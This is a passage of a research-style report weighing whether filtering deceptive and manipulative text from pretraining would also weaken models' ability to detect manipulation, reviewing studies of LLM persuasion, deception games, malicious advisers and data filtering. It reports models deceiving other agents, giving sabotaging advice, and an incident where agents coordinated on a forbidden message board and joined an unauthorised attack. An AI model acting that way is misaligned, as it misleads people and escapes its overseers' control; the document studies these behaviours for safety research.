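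Some of the easier methods are rhetorical. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which looks like an attempt to change what the target valued. In the third experiment's hidden games, o3 disclosed about five facts and asked 0.6 questions per game on average. It may have learned that long, informative answers tend to succeed, or it may have repeated familiar arguments about each topic.

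But some of o3's success had little to do with rhetoric. Human targets volunteered what they wanted, for example by asking which option was best for the environment. They may also have been willing to accept the persuader's choice when two proposals suited them equally well, whereas the bot always stuck with its original one. Judged by their assigned preferences, the targets in the second experiment never chose a worse proposal than the bot would have with the same information, and they chose a better one 19% of the time, so it would be wrong to say that o3 fooled them. The third experiment gives better evidence of rhetoric because the targets could change their values, but the researchers had to estimate those values from a survey.

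The results also suggest that o3 was good at using a target's beliefs and wishes but bad at finding them out. When it was given them, it worked out which facts would change the target's choice about three times as often as people did. Its weakness matters less in a romance scam, where Ellen tells Mark about her late husband, her savings and her loneliness without his having to plan any questions. Many people tell chatbots as much, which puts the chatbot close to the revealed condition.

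Moore and colleagues conclude that people understand mental states as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on associations between situations and tactics that tend to work in them. They accept that the scores don't prove this. o3 may have lost track of a long plan, or struggled with a bot that broke the ordinary rules of conversation by never offering anything unasked. Either problem would make o3 a worse persuader without showing that it lacked an understanding of minds.

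### Giving models examples of mind-reading

A better test of whether two abilities depend on each other is to change one and measure the other, as Ding and colleagues did with children. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came close in *Persuasion Should Be Double-Blind*, but they changed only the information in the models' prompts, not what the models had learned.

They began with an asymmetry in how beliefs and desires lead to action. Someone will go to the post office only if they believe it is open and want to send a letter. A persuader may have to supply both the belief and the desire to get them to go, but can stop them by removing either one. Similarly, the clerk will pay the invoice only if they believe the director sent it and want to please him. Someone trying to protect the clerk therefore has the easier job, because they need only undermine the belief.

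Zhang and colleagues used language models to write 6,275 persuasive dialogues based on this idea. The model playing the persuader wasn't given the other side's beliefs and desires and had to infer them during the conversation. When it inferred wrongly, another model corrected it. The researchers then gave some of these dialogues as examples to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked them to persuade a simulated person. For comparison, they gave the same models examples from DailyPersuasion, an older collection in which a single model had written both sides.

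Both a language model and four graduate students, who didn't know which examples each dialogue was based on, more often found the dialogues based on the new examples more persuasive. This suggests that attention to beliefs and desires helps a model persuade. But the two collections also differed in other ways. In DailyPersuasion, the person being persuaded sometimes seemed to know the persuader's secret strategy, which would make any example less useful. The students also judged conversations between machines, and nobody tried to persuade the students themselves.

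Another of the paper's measurements supports Moore and colleagues. The researchers had GPT-3.5 check whether the persuader in each dialogue addressed the other person's beliefs and desires. In the new collection 82% passed, compared with 55% in DailyPersuasion. When GPT-3.5 took the place of the person being persuaded, it rated 91% of the dialogues in both collections as convincing. It must therefore have rated many of the older dialogues as convincing even though they didn't address those beliefs and desires. GPT-3.5 may be a poor stand-in for a human being, but the result is consistent with o3's success with human targets.

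### What this could mean for a filter

Skladany's ban would remove research on how people think and decide. If models persuade mainly by piling up facts and familiar arguments, they can learn to persuade from sales pages, opinion columns and campaign leaflets, which the ban would leave in place. Detection might suffer more, because considering what the sender wants helps to detect manipulation in a message like the Friday email. In that case, a filter aimed at text about minds could leave much of a model's persuasiveness intact while damaging the understanding it needs to protect someone from manipulation. This is an inference from the experiments by Moore and colleagues, who did not remove any training text or test whether o3 could detect manipulation.

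It also rests on one game and on o3, a model now well over a year old. Moore and colleagues had already found the same pattern in OpenAI's earlier o1-preview, which won 78% of revealed games but fell 11 points behind people in hidden ones. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and two Llama models also struggled when they had to discover the bot's preferences. But today's leading models are far better at carrying out long plans. If they can now question the bot and use its answers, the gap between persuading people and understanding them may have closed, and this argument against filtering would lose most of its support.

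Detection may not need much understanding of minds either. A model could flag the Friday email because it resembles other frauds, just as o3 may persuade people by using arguments that often work. Filtering out scam reports would harm such a detector a good deal, however well the model understood people, while filtering out only psychology papers would do little harm.

Detection also doesn't always require the skill that o3 lacked. Someone reading an email has all the evidence in front of them, so the task is more like the stories about Tom and the apple than like questioning the bot. The weakness would matter more for an agent that had to investigate. To expose someone impersonating a director, it might need to ask about something only the real director would know, without revealing its suspicion, and then decide what to ask next.

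The inference is weakest for outright deception. A persuader in Moore and colleagues' game can win over a cooperative person without keeping track of what that person believes. Mark, by contrast, has to remember for six weeks what he has told Ellen, what she has noticed and which questions a real engineer could answer. The evidence from experiments with children that understanding minds contributes to lying is also stronger than Moore and colleagues' evidence that it drives persuasion. Removing text about minds might therefore weaken a model's ability to sustain or detect a long deception such as Mark's, but leave it able to persuade a stranger to support a policy, buy a product or make a donation.

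## Are models that deceive well also good at detecting deception?

If deceiving people and detecting deception draw on the same knowledge, anyone who is good at one should usually be good at the other. Psychologists have looked for this pattern in people, and since 2023 computer scientists have looked for it in language models, mostly by having them play party games in which some players are secretly killers.

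### How well people detect lies

Most people are bad at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from more than 24,000 people who had judged whether someone was lying, without special training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They accepted 61% of true statements but caught only 47% of lies, so they were somewhat too trusting.

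Most of these people were judging a stranger and had nothing to check the story against. The clerk who receives the Friday email, by contrast, could find out whether it is genuine with one phone call to the director. The 54% therefore measures how well people can detect a lie by judging the person telling it, not how often lies succeed in everyday life.

*You Can't Kid a Kidder* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2012) tested whether good liars are also good at detecting lies. Participants took turns telling truths and lies to a group and judging what the others said. Those who were better at distinguishing lies from truths also made statements that the others found harder to classify. Neither skill was related to intelligence or emotional ability, so the researchers suggested that people differ in a general talent for deception that covers both lying and detecting lies.

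This supports the claim of shared knowledge, but it is one small experiment, and the liars spoke face to face. Some people may lie well because they have a steady voice and a calm expression, neither of which would help a model that communicates in writing.

### Hidden killers

An early test on language models found that skill at deceiving and skill at detecting deception improved together. *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) describes a game in which several AI players were locked in an imaginary house. One player had to murder the others, who had to find a key and escape. After each murder, the survivors discussed who had done it and voted on whom to banish. The players were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-3.

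O'Gara focused on how well models played the killer. More advanced models were better in that role, as the other players banished them less often in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same results also show how well each model caught killers. The table averages each model's games over all four opponents.

| Model | Banished when playing the killer | Caught the killer when playing the innocents |
|---|---|---|
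| GPT-3 Ada | 53% | 30% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 61% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 53% |

The two newer models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were much better in both roles, but GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5. Part of the improvement in catching killers probably came from following the conversation better. GPT-3 Curie's players who had seen the murder voted for the killer 82% of the time without a discussion but only 70% of the time after one, so the killer sometimes talked them out of what they had seen. GPT-3.5's eyewitnesses always voted correctly, but an eyewitness can do that by remembering the murder, without being able to detect lies.

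Two years later, *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that models that were better at deceiving were no longer better at detecting deception. In the game, set on a spaceship, five crewmates make repairs while two impostors try to kill them. Players can call meetings, argue and vote someone off the ship. The researchers explained the rules to the models but gave them no examples of how to deceive. They ran 2,054 games with 18 models, filling the seven seats at random.

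They gave each model two ratings, one as an impostor and one as a crewmate, using the Elo system from chess. Every model starts at 1,500. An impostor's expected chance of winning is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rc − Ri)/400))

Ri is the impostor's rating and Rc is the average rating of the crewmates. After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1,600 has an expected 64% chance of beating a crew that averages 1,500. It would gain about 12 points for winning and lose about 20 for losing.

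Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher ratings than the other models as impostors, but only about the same ratings as smaller and older models as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models have been getting better at deception but not at detecting it.

However, the crewmate rating is a poor measure of detection. A crew can also win by finishing its repairs, so a model that never caught anyone could still earn a good rating. Models are also seated at random, and a crewmate is one of five on its team while an impostor is one of two, so a crewmate has less influence on the result. Even if the models differed as much in detection as in deception, their crewmate ratings would be closer together.

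Impostor ratings have problems too. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2 as every player. The impostors rarely lied outright. They mostly gave vague or hedged answers, more often when other players pressured them, but these answers had no reliable link to winning. The number of impostors mattered far more. A high rating could therefore reflect well-timed kills as much as skilful talk.

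Only one model played those games, so they don't show that a stronger deceiver would also gain nothing from talking. In O'Gara's game, players who hadn't seen the murder were less likely to vote against the killer played by the more advanced model in 19 of 24 comparisons. The more advanced models were no less likely to kill in front of a witness, so their advantage probably came from what they said.

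### Judging one statement at a time

Scoring individual statements should give a cleaner measure of detection than counting wins. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) did this with Werewolf, a game in which two of the eight players are werewolves who kill someone each night. By day, everyone debates whom to exile. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players recorded whether they thought it was. Over 100 games, the werewolves won 70 times and the villagers 10.

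When players flagged a statement as deceptive, they were right about 72% of the time. Flagging statements at random would have been right 69% of the time, because speakers had labelled 69% of all statements as deceptive, so the 72% doesn't show that players were much better than humans, whose figure is 54%. Agarwal and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 52%, below the 69% a player would have scored by flagging every statement.

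The players' suspicion scores are more informative. A randomly chosen deceptive statement received a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one only 55% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. By this measure, the models could barely detect deception.

Even that result depends on labels that are hard to trust. Villagers, who had little reason to lie, labelled 71% of their own statements as deceptive, compared with 76% for the werewolves. The labels covered omissions as well as false statements, and villagers often admitted to hedging or holding something back. Someone who reasonably trusted a cautious villager would usually have been marked wrong.

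Agarwal and colleagues hypothesize that deception improves faster than detection as models advance. WOLF can't test this because it doesn't compare weaker models with stronger ones.

### Doubting honest warnings

The rules of all these games require somebody to deceive, but *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which nobody has to. Four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three contain food and the other is a "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two who share score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. Anyone in the death room loses a point. One agent knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anybody has been told.

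The researchers put eight recent models in the informed role for 49 games each. On average, the informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of games, with rates ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

These rates cover different kinds of behaviour. Claude Opus 5 suggested the death room to another agent in 90% of its games. Grok 4.6 more often said nothing, or went along with a plan that would send somebody there. Casey and colleagues count this silence as deception because it leaves the others with incomplete information, though a narrower definition would exclude at least some of it. The prompt also told agents to maximise their scores and described the informed agent's knowledge as secret. The rates therefore measure how readily each model deceived within a game, not how skilfully.

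The other agents often doubted honest warnings. Claude Opus 5 deceived in every game it played in the informed role, and in the uninformed role it openly questioned 84% of the honest warnings it received. GPT-5.6 Terra hardly ever deceived, but it questioned 60%. Models that deceive a lot might expect deception from others, but Terra's high figure suggests this is at most part of the explanation. The models received an average of only about 30 such warnings each, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

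These warnings were all honest, so doubting them was always a mistake and doesn't show that an agent can detect lies. Agents that voiced doubt entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those that didn't. By Sperber and colleagues' standard, a vigilant agent has to believe true claims as well as reject false ones. To compare how well the models detect deception, the researchers would also need to know how often each one questioned a dishonest suggestion.

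The doubters had some reason to doubt the warnings. As far as they knew, nobody had information about the rooms, so a warning looked like a guess. It could also have been a trick, because with four agents and only three food rooms, an agent that wanted a room to itself had a good reason to call it deadly.

In another version, the researchers told every agent that one of them knew the answer, without saying which. Among games with an honest informed agent, the share in which somebody still entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4%. This was partly because the informed agents gave clearer warnings. But the listeners also became less sceptical once they knew that one agent had the answer, even though they had learned nothing new about how liars behave. Knowing that the company requires a second signature on large payments can help the clerk in the same way.

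The announcement also changed how the informed agents deceived. Six of the eight models became much less deceptive, but outright false statements appeared in 42 games, up from one. In 39 of them, the informed agent denied having the information when asked. An agent can stay silent when nobody suspects it, but it may have to lie once others ask questions.

Listeners may also have judged a warning by how much detail it contained. Casey and colleagues used two methods to make an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest, and under either method it behaved honestly in more than 90% of games. Only 4% of listeners questioned the long warnings produced by one method, while 37% questioned the short warnings produced by the other. If length was the reason, the listeners were relying on a poor clue, since a liar can add detail too.

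### Following bad advice

The first version of *Under the Influence* (Robinson et al., February 2026) measured persuasion and vigilance in the same five models. The models played Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto target squares. The character can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. While one model played, another gave advice. All the advisers had the correct solution, but some tried to help the player and others tried to make it fail.

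The table shows how each model did when it worked alone, when it gave bad advice and when it received bad advice. The third column is the share of puzzles that players could solve alone but failed when this model advised them. The last column converts the study's vigilance score into the share of puzzles that the model solved despite bad advice, excluding those it also failed alone.

| Model | Solved alone | Made other players fail | Withstood bad advice |
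|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 61% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 59% | 30% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | 55% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 43% | 32% |

GPT-5 was the best at misleading others and by far the hardest to mislead. The correlation between the last two columns, on a scale from −1 to 1, is about 0.73 across all five models but about −0.36 without GPT-5. The positive correlation therefore depends entirely on one model and is not strong evidence that the two skills go together. Robinson and colleagues conclude that puzzle-solving, persuasion and vigilance can vary separately.

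The adviser scores also reflect both a model's skill at misleading people and its willingness to do so. Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower because it sometimes gave good advice when the researchers had told it to mislead the player, but a model that won't mislead people may still be able to.

The most striking case is Grok 4 Fast, which could solve nearly every puzzle alone but resisted bad advice only about a quarter of the time. It could have told from the board that the advice was bad, without working out the adviser's motives. When models failed puzzles they could solve alone, they generally wrote less reasoning than they did without an adviser. They seem to have followed the advice without checking it.

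Warning players that the adviser might be malicious helped some models much more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall vigilance rose from 0.03 to 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it evidently had an ability that it wasn't using without the warning. Grok 4 Fast's vigilance rose only from −0.42 to −0.06.

On average, players solved 88% of the puzzles with a helpful adviser, but 37% when the adviser was malicious and they had not been warned. Models that solved more puzzles alone were not significantly better at persuading other players or at judging which advice to follow.

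A similar weakness appeared in the July 2026 security test in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agent that accepted "GO" as authorisation knew the rule against unauthorised harm, but it didn't check whether another agent had the authority to set the rule aside.

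One agent made up a deadline and another believed it, which fits the view that AI systems are better at producing deception than at detecting it. A single episode can't show how common this is, but it does suggest that some failures to detect deception have little to do with missing knowledge. For these failures, Robinson and colleagues suggest further post-training, or a separate model that judges other agents' intentions. Putting scam emails back into the training data might help much less.

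### Are persuasive models easy to persuade?

In a master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) found signs of the opposite pattern to GPT-5's. Nine fairly small open models took turns writing arguments about propaganda statements and reading one another's. Each played a series of invented people, such as a Ghanaian fisherman or a Russian AI researcher living in Germany. Before and after reading an argument, a model answered five questions about whether the statement was true. Roy measured how far its answers moved, with 0 meaning no change.

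The most persuasive models were Mistral-Nemo, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini. Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3-mini were also the two most easily persuaded. The model most resistant to persuasion, a version of DeepSeek R1 built on Llama, ranked only fifth at persuading. Roy suggests that some models reason more flexibly, which helps them write new arguments but also makes them easier to persuade.

The full ranking supports this only weakly. Across all nine models, better persuaders tended to be slightly worse at resisting persuasion, but the correlation between the two rankings is only about −0.22, which could easily be chance with so few models. Two models also went against the pattern. Llama-3.1-8B ranked second as a persuader and third in resistance, while Qwen1.5-7B ranked last as a persuader and seventh in resistance.

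The reader also mattered much more than the writer. Average shifts ranged from about 0.04 for the most resistant reader to 0.25 for the least resistant, while the most persuasive writer produced an average shift of only about 0.15. Phi-3-mini shifted by a similar amount whoever wrote the argument.

Phi-3-mini's answers may change whenever someone adds text to its prompt. Roy's measure records how far an answer moves but not in which direction, so it can't show whether the text persuaded the model or the model's answers are unstable. Giving the models an irrelevant paragraph of the same length would help to distinguish these explanations.

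Being easy to persuade is also different from being easy to deceive, because a good reader is persuaded by sound arguments. The arguments in Roy's experiment could support or oppose the propaganda, so a large shift might mean that the reader had been either misled or corrected.

### Why comparing models can't settle the question

Even a perfect measure of both skills would not settle whether filtering out manipulative text also removes the ability to detect manipulation. Suppose every model's deception score is its general ability plus 10 points learned from scam emails, and its detection score is its general ability plus 10 points learned from police leaflets. If general ability varies, the two scores will be perfectly correlated across models. Yet removing the scam emails from the training data would lower every model's deception score by 10 points without changing its detection score.

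Now suppose that both sets of 10 points come from the scam emails. The scores and their correlation would be the same as before, but deleting the emails would now damage both skills equally. The correlation therefore can't be used to tell whether filtering would work or backfire.

A weak correlation wouldn't prove that the skills have separate sources either. If two models learned both skills from the same emails, and one then went through extra training that improved only its ability to deceive, its two skills would no longer match, even though both still depended on the same text. The Among Us ratings may be an example. The models that stood out as impostors had gone through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards success at tasks, and this may have taught them to plan ahead. Planning may help an impostor, who has to arrange a murder and an alibi, more than it helps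 a crewmate deciding whom to believe. If so, the gap came from post-training and is little evidence of how much either skill depends on pretraining text.

Developers also trained the models in these games on broadly similar data, huge collections of text that presumably contained many scams and many warnings about scams. Researchers can't learn what a kind of text contributes by comparing models that were all trained on it.

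The human evidence has the same limitation, although Wright, Berry and Bird found that intelligence was unrelated to either skill, which makes general ability a less likely explanation for their result. Their participants might have become good at both by playing cards, working in sales, or growing up with a parent who lied a lot. The experiment can't show which of these experiences, if any, are necessary for becoming good at detecting lies.

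## What a model can still recognise after filtering

Researchers can test what a kind of text contributes by training two models that differ only in whether their data included it. The most direct evidence of this kind on recognition comes from a study of medical text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to filter out medical knowledge while preserving ability in biology. Models this small are too weak to show dangerous abilities even without filtering, so medicine stood in for the subjects developers would want to remove.

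### Keeping medicine out

The researchers counted symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs and diseases as medicine, and kept psychology, public health and childcare in the training data. They compared three methods. *Document filtering* deletes every document that a classifier labels as medical. *Token masking*, the loss masking that Wang and colleagues used on toxic text, lets the model read medical words but doesn't train it to predict them. *Token removal* also replaces each medical word with a blank marker, so the model doesn't read it.

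Document filtering is the crudest of these methods. The document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only about half the tokens in them were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, so deleting the flagged documents still left a good deal of medical text in the others.

To measure the damage, Rathi and Radford worked out how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

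slowdown = computing spent on the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. If each filtered model took 7,000 hours to train, an unfiltered model would match the document-filtered one after about 230 hours and the one with medical tokens removed in less than an hour. The slowdown grew with model size, so filtering worked better on bigger models.

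On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering made them slightly worse at biology and not noticeably worse at other subjects. Their answers to health questions were often fluent nonsense. When the researchers asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with token masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as the causes.

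### Telling medicine from everything else

Rathi and Radford then tested whether models that knew so little medicine could still recognise it. They trained a probe on each model's activations to separate medical words from others. The probes did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew.

The researchers also trained the largest models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal then refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with token masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one, so the increase isn't a general benefit of filtering. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, which means it had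 mostly learned to refuse whatever the request. The document-filtered model did better when the models were trained to reply with a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, but it still did slightly worse than the unfiltered model.

In tests with probes, token-filtered models could tell neurology or infectious disease from non-medical text about as well as the unfiltered model could, but they did much worse at telling papers on the two subjects apart. Document-filtered models did better at this.

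Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a filtered model can detect words it was never trained on. "Catheter" and "thrombus" are both unfamiliar to it, so it can pass the refusal test by refusing anything unfamiliar. But if neurology and infectious disease are equally unfamiliar, that won't help it tell them apart. The same account would explain why Longpre and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, found that filtering harmed the recognition of toxic text. Toxic text consists largely of words that are also common in harmless text, so they are familiar even to a filtered model.

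This account fits the results, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers ran the neurology test only on their smallest models, which had 61 million parameters. Token filtering also hurt small models on the easier task of telling medical words from others, but larger models caught up on that task and might catch up on the harder neurology test too.

The researchers trained the medical probes on about two million labelled tokens and included many health questions in the refusal training. The tests therefore show that a filtered model can learn to recognise medicine from labelled examples, but they don't show that it can do so unaided. A developer who wanted the same for manipulation would still need labelled examples of manipulation.

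### From medical words to lies

Nobody has repeated these tests with deceptive text, so we can only infer what they imply for deception. If Rathi and Radford's account is right, the implications are discouraging for filtering, because deception uses ordinary vocabulary. "Supplier", "invoice", "board meeting" and "confidential" all appear in honest business letters, so nothing in the Friday email would be unfamiliar to a model trained without any examples of fraud.

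A filtered model can misread a familiar word if the filter removed the relevant meaning. In one published example, models were asked how to tell a cold from Covid. The unfiltered model listed symptoms, but all three filtered models brought in low temperatures, and the one trained with token removal explained that a cold is a lack of heat. The filtered models had presumably learned the word from texts about weather. Similarly, a model that had never trained on fraud might take "I can't take calls" at face value.

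Refusing a whole subject is also much easier than judging what someone says about it. A developer can have a model refuse every medical question, but a company can't use a model that rejects every urgent invoice, because most urgent invoices are real. The model has to distinguish real invoices from similar fraudulent ones, which is closer to separating neurology from infectious disease, or sound medical advice from bad. The filtered models scored near chance on the medical exams, which test that kind of judgement.

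Rathi and Radford are more optimistic, and expect their results to extend to text that could help a model scheme against its developers, such as accounts of how researchers monitor a model's written reasoning or test it with staged temptations. That seems plausible because this writing has a technical vocabulary, as medical writing does. It seems less plausible for manipulative text in everyday language, such as a romance scammer's message to a widow about his day on an oil rig.

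### Filtering out biological weapons

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on larger models and a more dangerous subject, biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers tried to keep this material out of the 550 billion tokens on which they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. They measured success with multiple-choice questions on background knowledge that is harmless in itself. On the standard version of this test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when guessing would score 25%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

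The filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist of about 6,000, which a language model had drawn from 24,453 scientific papers. The strong version deleted every flagged document, removing 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a final stage of 50 billion tokens. The weak version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

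Filtering reduced the models' scores to about chance when the models rated each answer separately, and reduced them less when the models could compare the options. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account from one of the organisations behind the study, reports a slight loss of general knowledge with the strong filter and a minimal loss with the weak one.

The knowledge was also hard to restore. The researchers trained the finished models on 305 million tokens of papers about the filtered subjects, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. A few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. EleutherAI calls this resistance rather than robustness because it doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data.

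*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) later repeated the medical filtering with models of up to about a billion parameters, and the result was much less impressive. The largest document-filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This doesn't directly contradict the biology result, because a model can get better at predicting papers partly by picking up how they are written, which wouldn't be enough to answer exam questions. When Glarou and Jaggi also trained the model at regular intervals throughout pretraining to predict medical text badly, it needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up.

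### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

The filtered biology models could still use information given to them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a Claude model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstract, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it.

Adding information to the prompt could help a filtered model detect manipulation or produce it. A bank could include its leaflet on fraud and have the model check a clerk's email against it, while a fraudster could include a manual for writing fraudulent emails. EleutherAI suggests that companies that keep control of their models could let only trusted users connect them to databases of sensitive biology. A company could similarly give the leaflet to its fraud detector and keep the manual away from its public chatbot,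 although it couldn't stop users from pasting in their own manual.

But the researchers designed the biology questions to be easy for a non-expert with the abstract, so the model only had to find the answer and repeat it. The bank's leaflet warns that fraudsters invent deadlines, but it doesn't mention the supplier's five o'clock deadline. The model would have to apply the general warning to that case itself. A filtered model might be able to do that, but the open-book results don't show that it can.

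### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic tried filtering at about the same time. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance:

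(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The model's scores in science, code and general knowledge didn't fall significantly. However, the unfiltered model scored only about nine points above chance on the subject that was filtered out, so the experiment provides little evidence of how filtering would work on a model that had learned the subject well.

A more accurate classifier didn't always make a better filter. The most accurate one in advance tests was a Claude model with written instructions, but it was too expensive to run on all the data, so the researchers combined it with a cheaper classifier in two steps. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect the artificial documents in their advance tests differed too much from real ones.

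Neither this experiment nor O'Brien and colleagues' tested whether the filtered models could recognise a dangerous request. Chen, Tucker and colleagues nevertheless suggest filtering out research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to scheme, deceive or sabotage. They think this might make models less capable of such behaviour and less inclined towards it.

### Knowledge and propensity

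Filtering may not achieve those two aims equally well. O'Brien and colleagues wondered why it had worked for biology when earlier studies had found that it could backfire for toxicity. When they attacked the filtered models from Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining*, those models didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

They hypothesise that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as facts of virology, because only a small share of the documents contain it. Filtering would not work for propensities, such as being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests, because these don't depend on particular facts. On this view, Li and colleagues may be right that bad data can lead to good models, but only when the aim is to change a model's tendencies.

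The timing of the interventions offers some support. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40% of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start, presumably because the model had already learned a lot of medicine. Tice and colleagues could influence how a model chose to act much later in training. They added examples of good AI behaviour only in the last 1% of training before post-training, and the finished model chose the misaligned action only two percentage points more often than one that had seen such examples throughout. The comparison is loose because one team removed text and the other added it.

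Tice and colleagues' filtering result fits the hypothesis less well. Their model chose misaligned actions less often after they removed text about AI, so filtering can change what a model tends to do, though adding good examples had a much larger effect.

### Removing deception and keeping the ability to notice pressure

Deceptive behaviour looks more like a tendency than knowledge. Tang and Khanna (2026) point out in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* that a deceptive model has often learned the correct information. One of their models had learned that Concorde came from a factory in Filton, England, but agreed with a user's wrong guess when instructed to please the user. Deleting documents about Concorde would remove that knowledge without making the model honest.

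Tang and Khanna retrained two finished models instead of filtering the training data, so their experiment is only an analogy for filtering. But unlike the filtering studies, it tested how removing a model's deceptive behaviour affects its awareness of pressure.

One method was to train the models to respond to pressure with the reasoning and answers they had given without it. Deceptive answers fell from 67% to 0.7% in the first model and from 50% to 2.5% in the second. The models also mostly stopped discussing the pressure. The share of their written reasoning that mentioned the user fell from almost 100% to 34% in the first model and from 91% to 14% in the second. They became worse at following harmless instructions, and kept only 2 of 30 secrets, such as a planned surprise, down from 27 or 28. Probes could still find the pressure in the models' activations, so the models still represented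 it even when their written reasoning left it out.

In another method, the training examples began by acknowledging the pressure and deciding not to give in to it. The researchers also included practice at following harmless instructions. Deception fell to 1.0% and 2.5%, nearly all the reasoning still mentioned the user, and the models kept 28 and 25 of the 30 secrets. So removing deceptive behaviour doesn't have to stop a model from noticing pressure, and whether it did depended on whether the examples showed somebody noticing it.

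The same could be true of pretraining text. If so, a filter would do more harm by deleting Ellen's account, in which her sister becomes suspicious, than by deleting Mark's messages. Neither method withstood attack, though, as ten further training steps on deceptive answers brought back most of the deception.

### Which parts of manipulation a filter could reach

Manipulation combines facts, skills and tendencies, and a filter would probably affect each differently. The table sorts the main parts of manipulation by whether they most resemble facts, skills or tendencies. The likely effects are inferences from research on medicine, biology and toxicity.

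| Part of manipulation or its detection | What it resembles | Likely effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing how to fake a sender's address | Precise knowledge | Large, for attacker and defender alike |
| Knowing that people hurry under a deadline and fear blame | Knowledge found in almost all writing about people | Small for both |
| Imitating a director's tone, or keeping Mark's story straight for six weeks | Skill | Less practice, but the underlying writing and planning remain |
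| Lying when a lie would pay | Propensity | Modest, and later training can reverse it |
| Telling a false request from a similar honest one | Skill | Possibly large, because the words are ordinary |
| Stopping to check before paying | Propensity | Small, since it depends more on later training |

Skladany's list of banned research spans the first two rows. A blocklist could find papers that mention "loss aversion" or "the endowment effect" about as easily as it finds papers on virology. But a model trained without them might lose little more than the names and measured sizes of the effects, since it would learn the rest from ordinary writing.

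A filter would most clearly remove technical details, such as how to fake an address or how developers monitor a model's reasoning. A defender needs many of the same details, so losing them would also do the clearest harm to detection. But a company can easily put such details, such as a page about faked addresses, in the prompt of a model that needs them. The company would find it much harder to fit in what a model might have learned from thousands of ordinary-looking requests that turned out to be false.

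## Can manipulative and deceptive text be identified well enough to remove?

The medical and biological filters could rely on technical vocabulary, but manipulative text has hardly any vocabulary of its own. Anyone who wants to remove it first has to define manipulation, then label enough examples to train a classifier, and accept the mistakes it makes across the whole training set.

### Which parts of a definition appear on the page

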